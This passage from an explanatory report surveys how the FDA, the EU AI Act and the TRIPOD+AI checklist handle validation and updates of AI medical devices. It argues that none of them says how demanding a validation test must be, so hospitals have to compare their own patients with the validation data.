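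The FDA finalised its advice on updates in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Knobbe Martens, a law firm, explains that such a plan describes what changes a manufacturer will make to a device and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could therefore state in advance which results will lead to recalibration and which to retraining. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

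The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions of use. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must test these systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance to suit the intended purpose, and must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Their data must also account for the geographical and behavioural setting where people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires.

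TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, not how well the model should perform. The items include any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, predictors and outcome, and, if researchers examined it, how performance varies between hospitals or countries.

None of these documents specifies how severe a test must be. The FDA draft comes closest by recommending testing at different sites, but such a test can still be easy, as it was with the first validation sample for Debray and colleagues' thrombosis model. A manufacturer can follow the advice with a mild or a demanding test, so a hospital has to compare its own patients with those in the validation data to find out how demanding the test was.
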